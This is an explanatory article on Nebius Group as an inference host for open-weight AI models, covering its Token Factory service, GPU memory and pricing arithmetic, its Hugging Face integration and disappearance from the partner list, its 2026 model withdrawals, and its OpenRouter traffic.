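# Nebius as a host of open-weight AI models on Hugging Face and other developer platforms

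## What Nebius sells and why open-weight models need hosts

Nebius Group is a technology company in Amsterdam that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) and sells access to AI models running on its own machines. It was formerly Yandex N.V., the Dutch parent of the Russian search-engine company Yandex. In July 2024 it sold all its Russian businesses to a group of Russian investors, but kept several businesses outside Russia and roughly a thousand former Yandex employees. It took the name Nebius Group that August. In October its shares resumed trading on Nasdaq, which had suspended them in February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. Its chief executive is Arkady Volozh, a co-founder of Yandex.

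Nebius mainly rents out GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do most of the computing for AI. It runs them at its own data centre in Mäntsälä, Finland, and at other sites, for customers that include Microsoft and Meta. Its revenue in 2025 was about $530 million. A customer who rents GPUs still has to install a model on them and keep it running. In late 2024 Nebius began to sell that work too, through AI Studio, which ran published models and charged for the amount of text they processed. From February 2025 developers could also call the service from Hugging Face, the website where most developers of open models publish them. Nebius renamed the service Token Factory in November 2025. Bloomberg reported in *Nebius Releases Platform to Run Open Models, Rivaling Microsoft* (2025) that its models included OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Llama and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

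### Weights, tokens and endpoints

Token Factory sells inference on open-weight models. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, and a company that does this for others, on its own or rented hardware, is an inference provider, or host. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers its developer sets by training it on data. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published those numbers, so anyone with the hardware and a suitable licence can run it. The developer may still withhold much else. DeepSeek (2026), for example, offers the weights and code of its V4 models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, but describes the training data only in general terms. Hosts usually set their prices per million tokens, the units, often parts of words, in which models read and write text.

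Nebius sells inference in two forms. A serverless endpoint is a shared address for a model. Customers send requests to it and pay per token, while Nebius manages the hardware. A dedicated endpoint is a deployment reserved for one customer, who controls which version of the model runs. Nebius's *Run open models at production scale* recommends serverless endpoints for trying out models and for uneven workloads, and dedicated ones for steady traffic and for products that must run without interruption.

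In either case, the customer's software reaches the model through an API, a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. Nebius and many other companies accept requests in the format OpenAI devised for its own models, which makes it easy to switch hosts. The sample code in NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), for instance, loads OpenAI's software library and fills in NVIDIA's web address, an NVIDIA key and the name of the model. To move to another host with an OpenAI-compatible API, a developer changes those three values and can often leave the rest of the program alone.

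A router chooses the host for the developer. OpenRouter, the best known of these services, takes a request for a model and forwards it to one of several inference providers. In late November, seventeen companies served the August 2026 release of DeepSeek V4 Pro through OpenRouter, according to its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*. The developer can ask for the cheapest host, the fastest, or a balance of the two, and can require or exclude particular hosts. If a host returns an error, OpenRouter tries the next one.

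### Why a free download is not enough

Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro for free, but very few people own a machine that can run the model. To answer requests at a useful speed, a host has to keep all the weights in GPU memory. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters times the number of bits per parameter, divided by eight. Hosts and developers can reduce it by quantization, storing the weights at lower numerical precision, which sometimes reduces the model's quality.

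DeepSeek, which built V4 Pro, says the model has 1.6 trillion parameters. Nebius's figure of 862 billion is wrong and probably comes from the way the file packs the weights. V4 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most parameters sit in separate blocks, or experts, and only a few of these work on any one token. DeepSeek stores the experts at 4 bits per parameter and most of the rest at 8. The experts account for about 1.55 trillion of the 1.6 trillion parameters, based on the dimensions in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Two 4-bit numbers fit into one 8-bit slot, so counting slots instead of parameters gives about 830 billion. The scaling factors stored with low-precision numbers could make up the difference.

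At 8 bits per parameter, the weights fill 1.6 terabytes (TB), and at 4 bits they fill 0.8 TB. Data-centre GPUs commonly have 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so the weights need at least 20 GPUs at 8 bits and 10 at 4 bits. The published file, which mixes precisions, would need about 11. Nebius' price lists over the past year or so have also included OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a single GPU, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*.

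| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Memory for weights | 80 GB GPUs, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 4 | 59 GB | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 4 | 0.8 TB | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 8 | 1.6 TB | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1.4 TB | 18 |

These are minimums, because the GPUs also need working memory for every conversation in progress, and V4 Pro accepts up to a million tokens at a time. The mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce the memory needed by much. V4 Pro uses only 49 billion parameters for each token, which cuts computation, but the next token may use different experts, so all of them have to be in memory. A good consumer graphics card has 24 or 32 GB. So the need for a host is real for models of this size but much weaker for small ones, which a hobbyist or a modest company can run alone.

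Developers can rent the hardware. immers.cloud's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* lists a private server for the model with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, each with 141 GB of memory, for $37.37 an hour. That comes to nearly $900 a day, whether or not anyone sends a request.

A host can spread this cost over many customers. A GPU spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, and it can apply the weights it fetches to dozens of people's requests at once. Processing more requests together makes each token cheaper but makes each user wait longer. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* quantifies this trade-off for a rack of NVIDIA's newer GB300 chips, in a test modelled on the traffic of AI agents. A million tokens cost the operator 0.8 cents when each user received 103 tokens a second, and 11 cents when each received 234. Larger operators can also have lower hardware costs. SemiAnalysis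 estimates that an H200 costs a very large cloud company that owns its chips $1.22 an hour, or less than $10 an hour for eight.

### What one request costs

The most common list price for the August release of V4 Pro on OpenRouter is $1.32 per million input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens. A developer who sends a 10,000-token document and gets back a 1,000-token summary would pay 1.32 cents for the input and about 0.4 cents for the output, or about 1.7 cents in total. At that price, the private server would pay for itself only if the developer sent more than roughly 2,180 such requests an hour, or 36 a minute, around the clock, and the server could keep up with them.

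At the rates on OpenRouter, the same request would cost between about 0.6 and 2.6 cents, depending on which host runs the model. Many hosts also charge far less for input that they have recently processed and still hold in a cache. If 9,000 of the 10,000 input tokens were cached and billed at a typical 4.4 cents per million, the cost of the request would fall from 1.7 cents to about 0.6.

Long tasks cost much more, because the model may write many thousands of tokens of reasoning and the customer pays for those too. For *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, the testing company Artificial Analysis ran a set of demanding tasks through each host. The average task cost $1.85 on Nebius, about a hundred times as much as the summary. Only DeepSeek's own service was cheaper, at $1.77, and the most expensive host charged up to 2.8 times as much as the cheapest. Nebius's price for this model is therefore competitive,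 but a customer who could not use Nebius would find similar prices elsewhere.

### What a host controls

The host sets a model's price and also chooses its precision and speed. Artificial Analysis lists the April release of V4 Pro at 4 bits from one host, DeepInfra, and at 8 bits from another, SiliconFlow. Nebius itself uses different precisions for different models. Artificial Analysis' *Nebius* lists Qwen3.8 27B at 4 bits, MiniMax M3 at 8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning at 16. Nebius includes precision, region and price in its public catalogue data, so customers can often check what they are buying. On an older Nebius price list, *Token Factory pricing*, a fast version of DeepSeek-R1-0528 cost two and a half times as much as the base version.

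The host also chooses which versions to offer and for how long. In its *Legal quick guide*, a plain-language summary for customers, Nebius promises to announce model withdrawals in advance. However, its *Terms of Service*, in force since 13 January 2026, allow it to change or discontinue any part of the service without notice, and Nebius states in the guide that the terms prevail where the two conflict.

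Where Nebius processes a request depends on the type of endpoint. It may process requests to a public serverless endpoint in any of its regions and may change the region without warning. Nebius advises customers not to rely on these endpoints if they need a stable location. With a dedicated endpoint, the customer chooses the region and Nebius commits by contract to keep the processing there.

Customers have most reason to check how Nebius uses their text. Unless they opt out, Nebius may store their prompts and the model's answers in Finland and use them for speculative decoding, which speeds up inference by having a small draft model propose several tokens at once. The large model then checks each token and accepts or corrects it. Nebius tells customers in the guide that it does not use their content to train any model. But under section 7 of the terms, Nebius collects prompts and answers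 "for the purpose of training smaller Models used exclusively for Speculative Decoding", and its *Privacy Policy* has similar wording. Since the terms prevail, customers should assume that by default their text may help to train draft models, which Nebius then owns. They can prevent this by switching on zero data retention, after which Nebius keeps no copy of prompts or answers once it has processed a request. The setting applies to the customer's whole organisation and may make responses slower.

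A host can also decide who uses a model and for what. DeepSeek's MIT licence allows use for any purpose, but Nebius forbids using Token Factory for military purposes, surveillance, biometric processing, systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, or anything illegal. Customers may not resell the service as a standalone product or use it for competitive benchmarking, and they must follow the model developer's licence. Nebius can ask customers for proof of identity and suspend those who break the rules.

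It is harder to tell how far Nebius enforces these rules. The company reserves the right to screen or delete prompts and answers, but its terms do not describe routine checks. If a customer has switched on zero data retention, Nebius would also have no stored text to examine after a complaint, though it could still consult account details, IP addresses and other technical records.

Nebius controls only its own copy of the weights. It can lower that copy's precision, restrict access to it or take it offline without changing the file on Hugging Face. If a DeepSeek model is under the MIT licence, a competitor can offer the same weights on other terms without permission from Nebius or DeepSeek. A customer whom Nebius turns away, rightly or wrongly, can find another host that will accept the request or run the model on a rented private server.

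## The Hugging Face integration and its later absence from the partner list

In January 2025, Hugging Face introduced Inference Providers, a router that let developers pick a model on its site and run it on another company's hardware. Until then, its Python library had by default used a service that Hugging Face ran itself. The first four outside hosts were SambaNova, Replicate, Together AI and Fal, according to heise's *Hugging Face offers serverless inferences by third parties, at no extra cost*. Hugging Face added Nebius AI Studio, Hyperbolic and Novita on 18 February.

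Hugging Face's *Introducing Three New Serverless Inference Providers* (2025) announced "a swath of new models" and gave DeepSeek-R1 and the image generator FLUX.1 as examples. Both were already available through the service. *Unified Inference Across Multiple Inference Providers*, Hugging Face's release notes for the first version of the router, included sample code for DeepSeek-R1 on Together AI and for FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1, on Replicate. For these models, the hosts added in February gave developers more suppliers to choose from, which can help with price and reliability.

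### How a host joins

Nebius wrote its own connection to Hugging Face's Python library. *Nebius AI Studio provider added*, by Akim Tsvigun, Celina Hanouti and Lucain, lists new tests, documentation and a repair to image generation among the changes. Tsvigun signed the work with a Nebius email address. The code went into the library as pull request 2866 (a proposed change to shared code) and reached users in version 0.29.0. In the release notes, *Introducing 4 new Inference Providers*, Wauplin, one of the library's maintainers, thanks Tsvigun as an outside contributor. Hanouti, another maintainer, wrote the equivalent code for Hyperbolic and Novita.

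Under the rules in *How to be registered as an inference provider on the Hub?*, Hugging Face now requires a new partner to provide code, have a paid Team or Enterprise plan, run a billing service that Hugging Face can query, and keep a register that matches each model on Hugging Face to a model on the partner's own platform.

The host matches each model name on Hugging Face to one of its own models, so it decides which version a developer gets. An older version of Hugging Face's *Hub API* shows Nebius's entry for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. Nebius had matched it to "gemma-3-27b-it-fast", so a developer who requested Gemma 3 27B from Nebius through Hugging Face would have received the fast version.

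Hugging Face tests every registered model every six hours. It checks that the host responds, that the output has the right format, and that the first piece of text arrives within five seconds (the limit is 30 seconds for images and other tasks). It also checks that language models can call outside tools and produce structured output. If a test fails, Hugging Face temporarily removes the host from the active list and retests every hour. None of these checks compares the host's answers with those of the original weights, so a host that stored a model at lower precision could pass all of them.

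### Two routes for one request

The announcement included a short program for using Nebius. The program requests an image of "Bob Marley in the style of a painting by Johannes Vermeer", with "nebius" as the provider and FLUX.1-schnell as the model, although the sentence above the code refers to FLUX.1-dev, a different version. The request takes one of two routes, depending on whose key the developer enters.

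When a developer uses a Nebius key, Hugging Face's library formats the request and sends it directly to Nebius. Nebius generates the image, returns it, and charges the developer's Nebius account, so Hugging Face has no part in the payment.

With a Hugging Face token, the developer doesn't need a Nebius account. The request goes to Hugging Face's proxy server, which forwards it to Nebius. Under the current rules, the host attaches an ID to its answer. Every minute, Hugging Face sends the host a list of up to 10,000 IDs and asks what each request cost, in billionths of a dollar. For the document summary from the previous section, which cost about 1.7 cents, the host would report roughly 17 million. Hugging Face then charges that amount to the developer's account.

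Hugging Face adds no markup. It said in the February announcement that it might one day agree to share revenue with its partners, and it repeated the wording in August 2026 in *Baseten on Hugging Face Inference Providers* (2026), which introduced another host. For now it earns money indirectly, from the hosts' paid plans and from subscriptions. A PRO subscription, which cost nine dollars a month at the launch, includes two dollars of credit for use with any host, enough for about 116 of those summaries.

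Hugging Face's payment system wasn't ready when Nebius joined. In an early forum thread on prices, *Inference Providers*, Hugging Face said it was not yet billing for routed requests and was only deducting rough estimates from users' free credits. On 11 March 2025 its chief technology officer, Julien Chaumond, announced that users could now pay for requests beyond their credits. At first this worked only with Fal, Novita and Hugging Face's own service, which had built the billing connection. Nebius was not yet included, so for at least its first three weeks on Hugging Face, developers who wanted to use it heavily needed a Nebius key.

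Nebius also has less control when developers come through Hugging Face, because its zero-retention setting and identity checks apply to Nebius accounts, which those developers don't have. Any equivalent protection or penalty would have to come from Hugging Face or from an arrangement between the two companies.

A developer with a Hugging Face token, which works for every partner, can switch hosts by changing one word in the program. In the announcement, Hugging Face replaces "nebius" with "hyperbolic" and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. A developer using a Nebius key would also have to replace the key. In July 2025 Hugging Face made switching even easier for programs written for OpenAI's interface by letting developers add the host to the end of the model's name, as in "deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-0324:nebius".

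### Who gets the requests nobody assigns

Many developers never name a host, so the router chooses one for them. Hugging Face has changed the selection method at least twice.

In early 2025, requests that named no provider went to Hugging Face's own service, so Nebius received only the requests that developers specifically sent to it. A later release, Hugging Face's *Introducing LoRAs with fal.ai and Replicate providers*, added an automatic mode and made it the default. The library now used the first available provider in the user's order of preference, which could be set on the website. If the user had set no order, Hugging Face sorted providers by the number of requests it had routed to them in the previous seven days. Its OpenAI-compatible address also picked the most popular provider for the model. Providers that were already busy would therefore tend to get more requests, and a new provider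 had to persuade people to choose it by name.

By August 2026 the default had become the host that produces the most tokens per second. According to Hugging Face's *Inference Providers*, developers can instead add ":cheapest" to the model's name to get the host with the lowest price per output token, or ":preferred" to return to their own order of preference. If the router detects that the chosen host is unavailable, it is supposed to try another.

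The current version of Hugging Face's *Hub API* includes sample data for DeepSeek V4 Pro that illustrate what this means for a host. Prices are in dollars per million tokens. A fifth host, Featherless AI, has no figures.

| Host | Input price | Output price | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | not given | not given | 45.4 |
| Together AI | 2.10 | 4.40 | 40.1 |
| DeepInfra | 1.74 | 3.48 | 34.6 |
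| Novita | 1.69 | 3.38 | 24.7 |

On these figures, Fireworks would get every request without routing instructions, although it is only 13 percent faster than Together AI. Requests marked ":cheapest" would go to Novita. DeepInfra charges 3 percent more than Novita and is 40 percent faster, which many customers might consider a better deal. But because it is neither the fastest nor the cheapest, it would get only requests from users who chose it, plus any that the router diverted from a host that was having problems. The speeds come from Hugging Face's most recent test of each host, so a small change in one test could move a lot of traffic.

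The cheapest host by this rule isn't always the cheapest for a given job, because the rule ignores input prices. A June 2026 comparison table on Hugging Face's *Inference Providers* page shows Together AI as the cheapest host for what appears to be DeepSeek-V3, at $1.25 per million tokens for both input and output. Novita charged slightly more for output, $1.30, but only $0.40 for input. Summarising a 10,000-token document in 1,000 tokens would have cost about 1.4 cents on Together AI and 0.5 cents on Novita.

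The router has also malfunctioned. In December 2025 a developer reported several faults in the forum thread *Hugging face inference providers, inference through :cheapest variant does not work correctly*. When the developer requested the cheapest host of DeepSeek-V3, the router chose Fireworks, which Hugging Face's data marked as out of order for that model, and the request failed. The same request worked when the developer named Novita, the cheapest host that was running.

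Hugging Face does not seem to publish figures for each host, so it is hard to say how much traffic Nebius gained or lost through any of these rules. The switch to the fastest host may not have affected Nebius at all. A reply in the same December thread still described the user's order of preference as the default, and Nebius seems to have stopped serving models through Hugging Face within weeks of that reply.

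### From endorsement to absence

The partnership still seemed to be going well in November 2025. In its press release for the launch of Token Factory, Nebius (2025) quoted Chaumond as saying that working with Nebius had allowed Hugging Face to offer "faster and more reliable inference" to people who build on large open models. The quote is weak evidence about Nebius's speed, because Chaumond gave no figures and partners rarely criticise each other in a press release, but it is better evidence that both companies regarded the integration as active.

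The integration was still active in mid-December. A copy of Hugging Face's page on Nebius, which another website stored on 15 December, has working examples for four kinds of task: chat with Kimi-K2-Thinking, image description with Gemma 3, image generation with FLUX.1-dev, and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) with a Qwen model. Moonshot AI had released Kimi-K2-Thinking only the month before, so Nebius was still adding new models. A second copy, from 29 January 2026, has the same description of the company but nothing under the heading "Supported tasks".

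By August 2026 Nebius was no longer on the partner list. Hugging Face's table for that month includes only Novita from the three February arrivals. Hyperbolic is also missing, as is SambaNova, one of the original four. An undated older version of the same page lists all three missing companies. Both versions have 18 providers, because DeepInfra, OVHcloud and WaveSpeedAI have since joined.

These tables do not reliably show which companies were running models on a given day. Baseten appears in the older one, although Hugging Face did not announce it as a partner until 6 August 2026. Another old table, on a Hugging Face page that is still in circulation, lists only 11 partners, including Nebius. It lacks Featherless AI, Groq and Nscale, which were on the list by July 2025, so it is not evidence about 2026.

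In August 2026, Nebius's *Hugging Face* page still had instructions for developers to enter a key in the Nebius row of their Hugging Face settings. It also had sample code for image generation, a service Nebius no longer offers. The page is probably out of date, and Hugging Face's list is the better evidence for which hosts its router supports.

The two stored copies suggest that Nebius's models disappeared from the service between mid-December and the end of January. On 23 January Hugging Face approved an automatic update to its documentation, *Update Inference Providers documentation* (2026), but the public summary does not list the changes. Hyperbolic was still among the cheapest and fastest hosts in the June comparison table, so it probably left separately. Neither Hugging Face nor Nebius appears to have announced the end of the integration or given a reason for it. Hugging Face's *Changelog*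 for June 2026 does not mention any provider leaving, and the public record does not show which company made the decision.

Developers lose little in practice from Nebius's absence. They can still call Nebius directly through its OpenAI-compatible API with a Nebius key, or, if they only want the model, they can usually use another host on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's current sample code runs DeepSeek-R1 on Novita, and its Gemma 3 example lists Featherless AI and Scaleway as hosts. Nebius lost more, because developers browsing Hugging Face no longer see it listed as a host for the models it runs. For example, Nebius is one of the cheapest hosts for V4 Pro, but a developer who requests the cheapest host through Hugging Face will not be routed to Nebius.

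## Which models Nebius hosts and how soon it withdraws them

Nebius launched Token Factory on 5 November 2025 and moved all AI Studio users to it automatically. Most of the new features were for larger companies. Nebius said in its press release that administrators could now give each employee a role, keep projects separate, pay one bill and keep a record of changes for auditors. Customers could also fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) and deploy it without setting up servers. Nebius promised 99.9 percent uptime for dedicated endpoints, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month.

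One early customer, the e-commerce group Prosus, reported processing up to 200 billion tokens a day, or about 139 million a minute. Nebius claimed that the platform could handle "hundreds of millions of requests per minute", but it probably meant tokens, since that many requests would exceed the number of tokens Prosus processed each minute.

In the same release, Nebius put the number of models at both "40+" and "over 60". A Nebius price list from around the time of the launch has 30 text models, of which 18 are Chinese, 11 American and one French. Twelve of the Chinese models are Alibaba's Qwen models. On 3 November, two days before the launch, Nebius had shut down eight of the 30, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The other 22 included two smaller Llama models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and DeepSeek-V3-0324, both sizes of gpt-oss, NVIDIA's Nemotron Ultra 253B, and Qwen3 models with 30 to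 480 billion parameters.

### Cheap tokens and many buyers

Roman Chernin, a co-founder and the chief business officer of Nebius, expects cheaper inference to raise demand, because companies find more uses for models when each use costs less. He also argues that a market with many buyers is better for Nebius than one with a few very large ones. Microsoft and Meta rent GPUs from Nebius, but they also build their own data centres and can bargain hard. With open-weight models, a bank or an online shop can become a customer too.

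The first part of this argument works for Nebius only if use grows faster than prices fall. After a 70 percent price cut, customers would have to use more than three times as many tokens for revenue to stay the same. Even very large customers may not bring in much. At 10 cents per million tokens, the input price of a small Qwen model on the old list, Prosus's 200 billion tokens would cost $20,000 a day, or about $7 million a year. Nebius would need more than 70 such customers to match its 2025 revenue. (Prosus uses dedicated endpoints, so its actual bill will be different.)

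Nebius says its tools for fine-tuning and distillation can cut inference costs and response times by "up to 70%". Distillation means training a small model to imitate a large one, usually on a narrow range of tasks. Nebius gives no baseline for the figure, but it is plausible for customers who can switch to a much smaller model. On the old price list, Qwen3 30B cost 87.5% less than DeepSeek-R1-0528 for both input and output. Customers still pay for the training, and the small model may perform worse.

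Besides quantization and speculative decoding, Nebius reduces the cost of running a model through continuous batching, in which a new request joins the group a GPU is processing as soon as another finishes. It also stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every token. Nebius estimates that its optimised models keep about 99 percent of the originals' quality. In 2026 it bought two companies that specialise in inference, Eigen AI and Inferize.

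### Three rounds of withdrawals

Nebius dropped less popular models three times in 2026. A model with few users spreads the cost of its GPUs over few requests, which gives a host that wants to keep tokens cheap a reason to drop it.

The largest round of removals was on 13 April. Nebius' *Model deprecation info* (2026) lists 28 text and embedding endpoints for removal, some of them fast versions of the same model. The company also ended all image generation, including the FLUX models that Hugging Face had used to advertise the partnership. Nebius said it wanted to concentrate its hardware on text.

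On the same day, Nebius stopped offering LoRA models at per-token prices. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes a model cheaply by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged, so many customers can share one copy of the model, each with their own additions. Nebius now directs these customers to dedicated endpoints, which make sense only for heavy use. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Nebius had offered with LoRA, had a standard price of 6 cents per million output tokens. At that price, and at SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.22 an hour for an H200, a customer would have to generate about 20 million tokens an hour before reserving an H200 became cheaper.

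The June edition of Nebius' *Model Deprecations* (2026) covers 11 endpoints that closed on 22 June. Seven were fast versions. The other four were DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, INTELLECT-3 from the American company Prime Intellect, and GLM-5 from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5 led all open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index when it came out, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5 Scales Up*. Four months later, Z.ai had released two newer versions.

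Twelve more models were due to leave on 31 August, according to the August edition of Nebius' *Model Deprecations* (2026). They included Llama 3.3 70B, the last Llama model from the old price list. How long a model lasted varied a great deal:

| Model | Developer | Released | Withdrawn | Months, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | February 2026 | 22 June 2026 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | 13 April 2026 | 5 |
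| Hermes 4 70B | Nous Research | August 2025 | 31 August 2026 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | December 2024 | 31 August 2026 | 21 |

Neither age nor quality fully explains which models stay. Google's Gemma 3 27B, released in March 2025, was still available on Nebius in November 2026. It scores 5 on Artificial Analysis' index, while the best models there score 45. Perhaps enough customers have built products around Gemma to make it worth keeping.

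Under the policy in *Deprecated Models*, Nebius emails affected users before withdrawing a model and normally keeps it running for seven days, after which requests return an error. In the April round, it gave at least 13 days. Other hosts often allow more time. Novita AI (2026) gave 15 days in June, Heroku gave a month and Google Cloud gave three months. A week is short for a company that has to test a replacement on its own work before switching.

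Nebius does not redirect requests for a withdrawn model to a replacement. This is inconvenient, but the customer's program fails visibly instead of continuing with an untested model. The June and August withdrawals did not affect dedicated endpoints.

For Llama 3.3 70B, Nebius recommended Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 as the replacement. The Qwen model costs about a quarter less, at 10 cents per million input tokens and 30 cents per million output tokens, compared with 13 and 40 for Llama. Nebius probably earns a better margin on it, because it needs roughly a twentieth of the computation, using 3.3 billion parameters for each token where Llama uses all 70 billion.

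In four of the 12 cases in August, Nebius recommended a Chinese model to replace an American one, and in one case it recommended an American model to replace a Chinese one. Heroku also withdrew models that summer, and it recommended an American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to replace nine Chinese ones. Customers can ignore these recommendations, but those with a week to find a replacement may well follow them, so a host has some influence over which developers' models people use.

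### The catalogue in November 2026

In November Nebius offered 21 models through OpenRouter. Fourteen were Chinese: five from DeepSeek, four from Z.ai, three from Qwen and one each from Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The other seven were American, with two from NVIDIA and one each from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nous Research and Reflection. Twelve of the 21 had come out since the end of July.

These figures come from a copy of OpenRouter's page, but independent tests support them. Artificial Analysis lists 19 of the 21 models on Nebius, and a later version of its page adds a twentieth, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The remaining one is an embedding model, a type that Artificial Analysis doesn't cover. Artificial Analysis also lists nine models on Nebius that are missing from the OpenRouter page, such as Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3. With those included, Nebius had about 30 models in the autumn, 20 of them Chinese.

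The Chinese share was about two thirds on either count, slightly above the 60 percent on the old price list. But of the 30 text models on that list, Artificial Analysis still finds only four on Nebius: gpt-oss-120b, Hermes 4 405B and two Qwen3 models.

The high share of Chinese models probably reflects what developers publish more than any preference by Nebius. In the earlier Artificial Analysis list, the five highest-scoring models on Nebius are all Chinese, counting different settings of the same model once. The highest-scoring American model, Meta's Muse Spark Open, ties for sixth with a score of 39. The three models Nebius promotes at the top of its product page are also all Chinese.

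Muse Spark Open, released in October, is the only model Nebius hosts under Meta's name. Nebius withdrew Llama 3.1 405B in November 2025 but still hosts Hermes 4 405B, which Nous Research made by training that model further.

Nebius announced that it would withdraw two NVIDIA models, Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Ultra, on 31 August, but Artificial Analysis still listed speeds for both on Nebius after mid-October, and Nano is among the 21 models on OpenRouter. OpenRouter's page on Nano, *NVIDIA*, lists only one host, at the same price as Nebius. If that host is Nebius, withdrawing Nano would have left OpenRouter's paying users without a host for it. This may be why Nebius kept it, but the company does not appear to have explained the change. The August notice could also have been wrong about the withdrawals. It contains at least one other error, stating that the 31 July version of DeepSeek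 V4 Flash had been available since April.

### What a withdrawal changes

When Nebius closes a shared endpoint, customers can often find the same model elsewhere. The dates below, all in 2026, are when four hosts ended or planned to end shared access. DigitalOcean and Heroku are American cloud companies. A dash means no date is known.

| Model | Nebius | Heroku | DigitalOcean | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
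| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22 June | 15 July | – | 21 October |
| Kimi K2.5 | 22 June | 15 July | 8 September | – |
| GLM-5 | 22 June | – | 8 September | 21 October |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31 August | – | 18 August | 21 October |

A customer who relied on GLM-5 could have moved to Google Cloud in June and kept using the model for four more months. Modular, another host, was still selling GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 after Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in mid-August.

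However, the table also shows that hosts tend to drop the same models within a few months of each other. They face similar costs, so they can do this without coordinating. An older model can therefore lose most of its shared endpoints even though no single company can remove it.

When a host withdraws a model from shared access, people who still need it have to pay for their own deployment. Novita suggests dedicated endpoints to customers who need an old version, and Google Cloud lists a way to deploy each of the 16 open models it retired in October. This is harder with larger models. At 8 bits per parameter, Llama 3.3 70B fits on one 80 GB GPU, while GLM-5, with 744 billion parameters, needs at least ten. A small company that loses shared access to GLM-5 might therefore be unable to keep using it.

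Nebius gave commercial and technical reasons for its withdrawals, not safety ones. Withdrawing a model because people were misusing it would have much the same effect. Users without their own hardware would have to find another host, which might stop some of them, especially if several hosts acted together. Anyone with enough GPUs could still run the model themselves. Z.ai's weights for GLM-5, for example, are on Hugging Face, and an 8-bit copy would take less than two hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

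## Nebius on OpenRouter: its share of traffic and the fidelity of hosted models

On OpenRouter, Nebius can get requests without being the fastest or cheapest host. When a developer states no preference, OpenRouter first looks for hosts that have had no significant outage in the last 30 seconds. It then picks at random among the cheapest of them, weighting each by the inverse square of its price.

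In the example in OpenRouter's documentation, one host charges $1 per million tokens and another charges $3. Their weights are 1 and 1/9, so the cheaper host is nine times as likely to get the request. A host that charges only 10 percent more than its rival still gets about 83 requests for every 100 that go to the rival, whereas Hugging Face's ":cheapest" option would send it none.

Developers can override this rule by adding ":nitro" to the model's name to get a fast host or ":floor" to get a cheap one. Nebius tells developers who want to use only Nebius to list it as the only permitted provider and turn off fallbacks to other hosts, so that a request fails if Nebius can't answer it. OpenRouter recommends turning off fallbacks for customers who must use a particular company or region for legal reasons, but this does not fix the region on Nebius's serverless endpoints. Developers can also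 filter hosts by numerical precision, according to Genkit's *OpenRouter plugin*, but the filter relies on the precision each host declares.

Several software libraries include a connector for Nebius. This differs from routing because the developer chooses Nebius before the library sends anything. LiteLLM, a library that gives many companies' APIs a common format, requires a Nebius key and the prefix "nebius/" before the model's name, according to LiteLLM's *Nebius AI Studio*. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, sends requests straight to Nebius's address. Pydantic AI, a similar toolkit, reaches Nebius through Hugging Face, a route that has probably stopped working. None of this traffic appears in OpenRouter's figures. Connectors are also weak evidence of use. For example, the Strands sample code requests DeepSeek-R1-0528, which Nebius no longer seems to offer.

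### The jump in November 2026

Nebius handled 0.0 to 0.3 percent of OpenRouter's daily tokens from 1 July to 17 November, according to *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) by Vantage, a cloud-cost company that tracks each host's traffic. On 18 November, Nebius's traffic rose from 129 billion tokens to 678 billion. The last column below shows estimated billings divided by the number of tokens.

| Date | Tokens | Share of OpenRouter | Estimated billings | Per million tokens |
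|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November | 62 billion | 0.2% | $18,000 | 29 cents |
| 17 November | 129 billion | 0.3% | $22,400 | 17 cents |
| 18 November | 678 billion | 1.2% | $35,000 | 5 cents |
| 24 November | 825 billion | 2.2% | $105,500 | 13 cents |
| 25 November | 876 billion | 2.4% | $92,200 | 11 cents |
| 27 November | 635 billion | 1.7% | $65,100 | 10 cents |

Vantage takes the token counts from OpenRouter's public page for each host, but it estimates the billings. According to its *Methodology*, it splits the tokens into input and output and multiplies each part by its price, after cache discounts where it has the data. If it doesn't know the split for a model, it assumes 80 percent input. Some details are clearly wrong, such as the $279 that Vantage attributes to a free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash on 27 November.

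Vantage's other estimate for 27 November, $303,500, ignores cache discounts. Caches supplied more than 90 percent of the input for Nebius's two most used models, so $65,100 is probably much closer to what customers paid.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, released in October, made up 71 percent of Nebius's tokens on 27 November but only 16 percent of its estimated billings. Kimi K3.1 Pro made up 13 percent of the tokens and 63 percent of the billings. Estimated billings averaged about 49 cents per million tokens for Kimi and about 2.4 cents for Flash. Nearly 99 percent of each model's tokens were input (for Flash, all but about 6 billion of 448 billion), as one would expect from agents that resend the same long history at every step.

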